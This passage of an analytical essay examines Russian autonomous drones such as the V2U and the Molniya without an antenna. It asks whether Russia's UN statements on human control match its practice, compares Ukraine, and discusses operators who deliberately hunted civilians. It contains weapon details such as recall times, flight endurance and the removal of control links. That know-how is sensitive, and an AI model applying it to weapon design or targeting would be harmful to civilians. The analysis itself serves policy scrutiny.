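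AIN and the Molfar Intelligence Institute reported in late November 2026 that some Molniyas use the cheap Susanin navigation module, which is a reason for caution when counting these drones. A Molniya with this module and no antenna might be flying to a single building that a person marked on a map, and from the ground it would look the same as one searching for propane tanks.

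## Competing explanations of the gap between statement and practice

The Uran-9 was nearly useless in Syria without its operators, while the Molniyas that attacked Zaporizhzhia had no operators after launch. The table gives the decision chain for these two weapons and three others. The V2U row describes the drones that came down in the autumn of 2025 and had no modem. The last row is based on Meduza's summary of the Ukrainian officials' account of 6 July 2026.

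| Weapon | Area | Kind of target | Particular target | Moment of attack | Calling it off | Time beyond recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uran-9 | Operator | Operator | Operator | Operator | Operator, while the radio works | Close to zero, if it stops when the link fails |
| Lancet | Crew | Crew | Crew | Operator | Operator, until the link fails | Up to about 90 seconds after lock-on |
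| Ordinary Molniya | Operator | Operator | Operator | Operator, by locking on | Operator, until the link fails | About 36 seconds from 1 km |
| V2U without a modem | Planner | Planner, within what the software recognises | Software, probably | Software, probably | Nobody, after launch | 40 minutes to an hour |
| Molniya without an antenna | Planner | Planner and developers | Planner picks the site, software the object | Planner roughly, then software | Nobody, after launch | 18 to 36 minutes at an assumed 100 km/h |

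The rows are roughly in order of first use, but they do not show the operator steadily disappearing. Most Molniyas still have one, at least one V2U had a modem again by February 2026, and some Gerans gained a video link that the original never had. Bondar finds that Russia adds AI selectively, in narrow functions that solve a particular problem at the front. A good explanation has to cover the drones that gained a link as well as those that lost one.

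### Control exercised before launch

A Russian diplomat could argue that the table shows no gap. Russia tells the UN that the official who gives a weapon its task is responsible for it, and that limits on area, time and type of target count as control. In every row, a person set the area and the type of target, so every weapon was under human control by that standard.

Russian diplomats were already objecting in April 2018 to reserving the choice of target for people, almost seven years before the V2U's first known attack, so Russia did not invent this argument to excuse the V2U. Other countries have built weapons on the same principle. Bode and Watts note that many people consider Israel's radar-hunting Harpy an autonomous weapon, although it is unclear whether any army has used it in that mode.

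Hardly any weapon could fail this test. A V2U's battery limits its flight to about an hour, which also limits the area it can reach. A planner would therefore limit both the duration and the area of an attack just by launching the drone toward Ukraine. The planner would also have to name a kind of target, but a category as broad as "vehicles" would be enough.

Even on this lenient reading, Russia may not have met its own standard that the responsible official should have adequate knowledge of how the weapon works. In May 2025, according to reports relayed by the Institute for the Study of War, Russian forces were launching drones, almost certainly V2Us, in test groups of two to six. Ukrainian officials also describe the flights over Zaporizhzhia as tests. An official who launches a drone to find out how its software behaves cannot already know. The official may have seen good results from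 a Russian test range first, but Russia has published none.

Legal reviews raise a similar problem. Russia told the GGE that it reviews new weapons at every stage of development, but volunteers developed the Molniya in garages, outside the formal procurement system. Bondar quotes Defence Minister Andrei Belousov as telling military correspondents that he was fully satisfied with "garage-level development and assembly". The ministry may have reviewed the Molniya when it began to pay for it, but a legal review seems unlikely while volunteers were still developing it.

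### A weapon that nobody can stop

The argument that Russia's practice contradicts its stated position rests on whether an operator can call off an attack. Russia lists intervention and deactivation among its means of control, but nobody can intervene in the flight of a drone that has no receiver. Such a contradiction would not in itself be a legal breach, because a position paper is not law.

Gerald Mako's summary for the Lieber Institute supports this reading, perhaps unintentionally. He says Russia argues that commanders need not be in the loop for every attack, because they can keep oversight "through mission planning and abort authority". A V2U without a modem flies a planned mission that nobody can abort.

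Whether that is a breach depends on whether intervention is an obligation or an option, and Russia's papers present it as both. Three readings are possible:

| Reading of Russia's papers | Lancet and ordinary Molniya | V2U without a modem, Molniya without an antenna |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Somebody must be able to intervene throughout every attack | Breach once the link fails | Breach from launch |
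| Engineers must build in a way to intervene, but a commander may rely on other limits | No breach | Breach |
| Intervention is one option among several | No breach | No breach, if the planner limited the area or the targets |

The middle reading fits the papers best, since they use both "should" and "can" for intervention. It is also the most practical. The strictest reading would rule out any radio-controlled weapon that loses its signal behind a building, including the Uran-9, and no army could meet that standard.

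On the middle reading, the argument for a breach doesn't depend on what the V2U's software does, which is disputed. Russia's 2025 submission applies the requirement to all weapons "with AI technologies", so it would cover a drone that uses AI only to navigate to one building as well as one that searches for trucks. The argument rests only on the missing modem and the presence of some AI, both of which are easier to establish than autonomous target selection.

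Russia could still argue that a program on board the drone is the "upper-level control system" in its papers, but a drone supervised only by its own software is hard to describe as under human control. Russia could also point to the weaker wording of its June 2026 paper. That wording is a better defence for the Molniyas of July 2026 than for the V2Us of autumn 2025, which flew while the 2025 wording was Russia's latest.

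Domestic legislation probably won't make the requirement firm. Bondar reports that on 18 March 2026 Russia published a draft AI law for discussion, with rules on liability, transparency and certification. The draft explicitly exempts defence and security.

### Jamming, with Ukraine as the comparison

Russia's stated position on human control changed little between 2018 and 2025, so it can't explain why Russian weapons changed so much. Jamming is a better candidate, because it became far more intense over the same years and a drone that needs no link to an operator can keep working when such links are jammed.

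Jamming also explains why some drones gained a link. Russian developers who simply wanted to remove people from the decision would have had no reason to put a mesh modem into a V2U or a camera and a modem into a Geran. The wrecks are roughly what one would expect from developers who wanted drones to reach their targets, and so dropped the link when it kept failing and restored it when a better radio became available.

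Ukraine is a useful comparison because its drones also face heavy jamming, but its government does not share Russia's diplomatic position. The two armies have mostly taken the same approach, whereas they should have diverged if doctrine were the main cause. According to the Institute for the Study of War, both had been working on machine vision since at least mid-2023, and both turned to fibre-optic cable when the software performed worse than they had hoped.

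Ukraine may have used a fully autonomous drone first. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* retells an account by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone engineer who spoke to *New Scientist*. He said that Ukrainians programmed ten quadcopters before launch and sent them toward Russian positions near Bakhmut with no video or other connection. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. People then flew other drones over the area and found that the ten had hit a couple of soldiers and a truck.

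The *New Scientist* report appeared on 10 June 2026 and dated the test to two years earlier, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). The test therefore took place in about mid-2024, some months before the V2U's first known attack. If Kokhanovskyy's account is right, people also decided less in this test than in Zaporizhzhia, because a planner set the area but the drones could target anything they could see.

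His account deserves the same caution as ZALA's advertising because he works in the industry, and UNITED24 Media describes his statements as the only evidence that soldiers have died in this way. But a Ukrainian who wanted to make his country look good would probably not have mentioned killing everything in sight.

Ukraine's stated policy is stricter than Russia's, but its scope is unclear. UNITED24 Media reports that the defence ministry's current rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify the target "in the final stages of interception". The same article says that Ukraine has no official policy or framework on the deployment of autonomous weapons. Both statements could be true if the rules are internal instructions and the article means that Ukraine has no public policy. Because the verification rule refers to "interception", it may have been written for drones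 that attack other drones, in which case it would cover much less than it seems to.

Ukraine has its own gap between statement and practice. In May 2025 Mykhailo Fedorov, then the minister for digital transformation, announced a "mother drone" that carries two small attack drones up to 300 km and can find, identify and strike targets autonomously. The Institute for the Study of War thought it unclear how autonomous the system was. Fedorov later became defence minister. Meduza reports that after leaving that post, he said Ukrainian forces were testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently. There are no reports of deaths from attacks in these tests. The tests appear to break the ministry's rules, unless the rules make an exception for tests or came later.

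Two governments with different stated policies have both tried drones that nobody can call back. This is fairly strong evidence that conditions at the front matter more than policy. It is weaker evidence that policy doesn't matter at all, because nobody has published comparable numbers. Russia was launching dozens of V2Us a day in the spring of 2025, though those drones probably still had modems, while the public record for Ukraine consists of a few tests. Ukraine's rules might explain the difference, but so might the shortages of money, computing power and AI specialists that the Institute for the Study of War describes.

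The two armies also face different risks when a drone makes a mistake. A Ukrainian drone that picks the wrong truck is likely to hit a Ukrainian citizen, because most of the war takes place on Ukrainian territory, including Crimea. A Russian drone over Zaporizhzhia puts no Russian city at risk. Ukraine therefore has a reason, apart from its policy or ethics, to keep a human operator.

Jamming is a reason to fly a drone without an operator, but it doesn't explain why the drone was sent to a petrol station. It also doesn't prove that Russia had no alternative, because in mid-2025 Russia was ahead of Ukraine in fibre-optic drones and could have used them despite their shorter range.

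McAuliffe (2026), who works on weapons technology at the University of Notre Dame, worries in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* that such incentives will push aside human decisions about proportionate force and the protection of civilians. She applies the warning to both Russia and Ukraine, and the comparison between them gives her good grounds for doing so.

### Great power status

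Anna Nadibaidze, a political scientist at the University of Southern Denmark, has tried to explain Russia's diplomacy rather than its weapons. She notes that analysts usually say Russia opposes new rules because it wants to develop military AI freely, but many of them also say it is behind the United States and China. Russia has opposed treaties, political declarations and even a voluntary code of conduct, although a country that is behind might be expected to welcome limits on its rivals.

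Nadibaidze read Russia's papers and listened to recordings of its speeches at CCW meetings from 2014 to March 2022. She concludes that Russia's view of itself as a great power, along with self-interest, guides its position. Russian leaders want a world with several centres of power, in which no group of states sets standards for the rest. They also want other great powers to treat Russia as an equal.

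The history of "meaningful human control" fits Nadibaidze's account. Russia at first accepted that the concept might be useful to the talks. By 2019 its representative was warning that states could use it to serve narrow national interests, and in a 2021 statement Russia insisted that each state must decide for itself how to exercise control. Nothing about the technology required that change. Nadibaidze also finds the same suspicion of "politicised" humanitarian arguments in Russian statements about mines and cluster munitions, which is good evidence that Russia's objection isn't specific to AI.

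The puzzle is less convincing, because a country that is behind can have sound reasons to reject limits. A ban might make its disadvantage permanent, and the country might expect its rivals to cheat. The United States and Israel also opposed binding rules in November 2026. Israel doesn't claim to be a great power, so a state can evidently oppose such rules without being motivated by great-power status. Nadibaidze doesn't claim that identity alone caused Russia's position, and she doesn't dismiss the strategic motives.

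Her expectations have held up well. She thought Russia would stay in Geneva, where the consensus rule gives it a power similar to its Security Council veto, and would resist anything it saw as a slight to its status. In March 2022 Russia stalled the GGE over procedure, complaining that European restrictions discriminated against its delegation. It also began the November 2026 review conference with a dispute over procedure.

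Great power status can't explain the practices in the table, though, such as an engineer's decision to leave the antenna off a Molniya. Nadibaidze's account does explain why Moscow may see no contradiction between those practices and its UN papers. If only Russia may judge whether Russian control is sufficient, then an outsider who finds a breach has applied a standard that Russia never accepted. This also explains why Russian diplomats list many means of control but refuse to say how much of any of them is enough.

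### How use lowers the accepted standard

Bode and Watts argue that armies set the standard of human control by using weapons, whereas most people assume that governments agree on a standard first and armies then follow or break it. In their account, developers automate one more function, which leaves the operator with less to decide. The army uses the weapon, few people object, and that level of control becomes normal without anyone having argued for it. They write that these precedents "have neither been openly acknowledged nor scrutinised".

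Bode and Watts draw on a catalogue of 24 loitering munitions that at least 16 states have acquired, and on studies of the wars in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. Most makers promise that an operator will approve each strike, but Bode and Watts conclude that sensors which pick out targets over a larger area and a longer time have made it harder to predict where, when and against whom a weapon will use force. As a result, human control over a particular attack may be "more nominal than meaningful".

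The V2U is a reasonable test of Bode and Watts's argument, because they published in May 2023, before anyone outside Russia had noticed the drone. They could then find claims of AI for only two weapons in the catalogue, the Lancet-3 and the Turkish Kargu-2. Three years later, Russia had probably used a drone that selects its own targets, a change in the direction they expected.

Jamming would produce the same result, however, so the V2U alone can't show which explanation is right. The drones that regained a link are better evidence, because if use steadily lowered the standard, there would be little reason to bring the operator back. The mesh modems suggest that Russian developers value an operator whenever they can get a signal through. They may do so because a person hits more targets rather than because a person makes better moral judgements, but somebody can still call off the attack.

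Bode and Watts have a stronger case about what people accept. People seem to have accepted weapons that cannot be recalled, but not yet weapons whose software helps choose the target. An ordinary Geran flies for hours with no way to recall it, and its lack of an operator has drawn little comment since 2022, presumably because a person chose the coordinates. The Molniya attack in Zaporizhzhia drew worldwide attention because software was meant to choose part of the target.

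Russia's diplomacy also fits Bode and Watts's account. Russia wants to exempt existing highly automated systems from special restrictions, so using a system helps protect it from them. The weaker wording on intervention in June 2026 is thin evidence, but it is the change Bode and Watts would predict.

The main evidence against Bode and Watts is that about 100 other governments supported binding rules in November 2026, which they would not have done if battlefield practice had quietly persuaded them to accept less control. Bode and Watts want such rules themselves. Some of the limits they would put in a treaty, such as how long a weapon operates and over what area, already appear in Russia's list of options, but Bode and Watts would make them compulsory.

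### The dispute over how autonomous the weapons are

Each of these explanations assumes that Russia has used weapons that choose targets, or at least fly, without an operator. Specialists have disagreed about whether it has.

In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War wrote that neither side had used AI drones "at scale" and that talk of an immediate revolution was premature. This claim was about numbers, and the same report relayed a Ukrainian expert's description of a Russian drone that detects, classifies and selects targets and can strike without an operator's approval. Its coloured wings, Jetson computer and 3 kg warhead identify it as the V2U.

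Russia was launching 30 to 50 V2U drones a day, which amounts to two to four times as many in a month as the Lancets it used in September 2025. If all those flights had been autonomous, the institute's conclusion would have contradicted its own figures. The conclusion is defensible because early V2Us had modems, but the report didn't draw that distinction.

In an article published on 13 April 2026, Mako wrote that machine vision helps with navigation and target recognition but that "final engagement decisions remain with the human commander". He discusses short-range piloted drones, Lancets and Shaheds, but not the V2U. He is mostly right about the weapons he discusses. But he also presents his finding as consistent with Russia's statements about human oversight, and such statements are poor evidence of what Russian forces do.

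In the same month Bondar concluded, largely because the drone had no modem, that Russia had "likely" fielded a fully autonomous drone. Where she and Mako conflict, her evidence is better, because a person can't make the final decision remotely without a communications link. Mako could reply that the "final engagement decision" is the order to launch. He and Bondar would then agree about the facts but disagree about what to call them, much as Russia and its critics do.

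Later reports have returned to the question of how many such drones are in use. Zakharchenko (2026), in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia*, described AI-controlled Molniyas as in mass use by 3 July, but there is still no public count of them. In August Meduza wrote that only lock-on had so far been used on a large scale. In late September McAuliffe still described both countries as "racing toward" full autonomy, and thought hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones could plausibly be operating within a few years.

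The most defensible position is that Russia has flown AI-equipped drones without an operator, that some of them probably selected targets, and that they made up a small share of its drones. This is enough to support the argument about a breach, which requires only one such weapon, but not the claim that Russia has given up human control in general.

### Operators who pursued civilians

Evidence from Ukraine shows how direct human assessment of each target can fail to protect legal and ethical norms. Bode and Watts call such assessment a "firewall" for those norms, and diplomats and campaigners who want a person at the controls usually assume that the person will restrain the weapon.

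Russian operators have used small piloted drones to hunt civilians, a practice known as a "human safari". The operator watches live video, picks out a person or a car and steers the drone into it. According to Mako's Lieber Institute article, the UN and Human Rights Watch have reported widespread and systematic attacks of this kind. They found that Russian forces deliberately targeted civilians, spread terror and drove people from their homes, and that this may amount to crimes against humanity.

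Mako also reports that short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in 2025, a total 120% higher than in 2024.

Some of these drones were controlled through a fibre-optic cable, the best control link available. Russia has used fibre-optic drones on a growing scale, and one first struck the outskirts of Kharkiv in late February 2026. Mako points out that the cable provides the "timely intervention and deactivation" that Russia lists among its means of control. The operator of such a drone answers all five questions in the decision chain and can call off the attack until almost the moment of impact. A stricter standard of human control would not have prevented attacks by operators who wanted to hit civilians.

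Mako goes too far when he offers the casualty figures as evidence about "AI-assisted drones". The figures cover short-range drones of every sort, and he doesn't separate those with machine vision from those that a person flies by hand. The figures also don't separate deliberate attacks from mistakes. In the deliberate attacks, a person chose the victim, even if software steered the drone for the last few hundred metres.

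Because human operators chose the targets, the attacks are evidence about human control rather than autonomy. They show that a live picture and a working link are not enough to protect civilians, but they can't show whether drones that select their own targets would kill more civilians or fewer. A fair comparison would need the number of civilians harmed per flight for each type of drone, which nobody has published. It would also need the number of times an operator saw a civilian and called off an attack, and armies have little reason to release video of those cases.

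Software would not necessarily do better than human operators. Russia argues that machines make fewer errors than people, and a machine would have no wish to hunt anyone, but the operators who hunted civilians did so deliberately. Their commanders either ordered these attacks or failed to stop them, and the same army would choose the targets for an autonomous drone. In Zaporizhzhia, according to the Ukrainian account, somebody had trained the software to look for propane tanks and sent it to a petrol station.

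A drone operator watches the victim on a screen and chooses to continue, so the video, if investigators obtain it, is evidence of intent. If the drone has no link to an operator, investigators have to look for intent in the planner's instructions and the code. Russia says the official who gave the order is responsible in either case. Mako notes that Russian criminal law penalizes breaches of the laws of war, but he cites no Russian prosecution for a drone attack on civilians.
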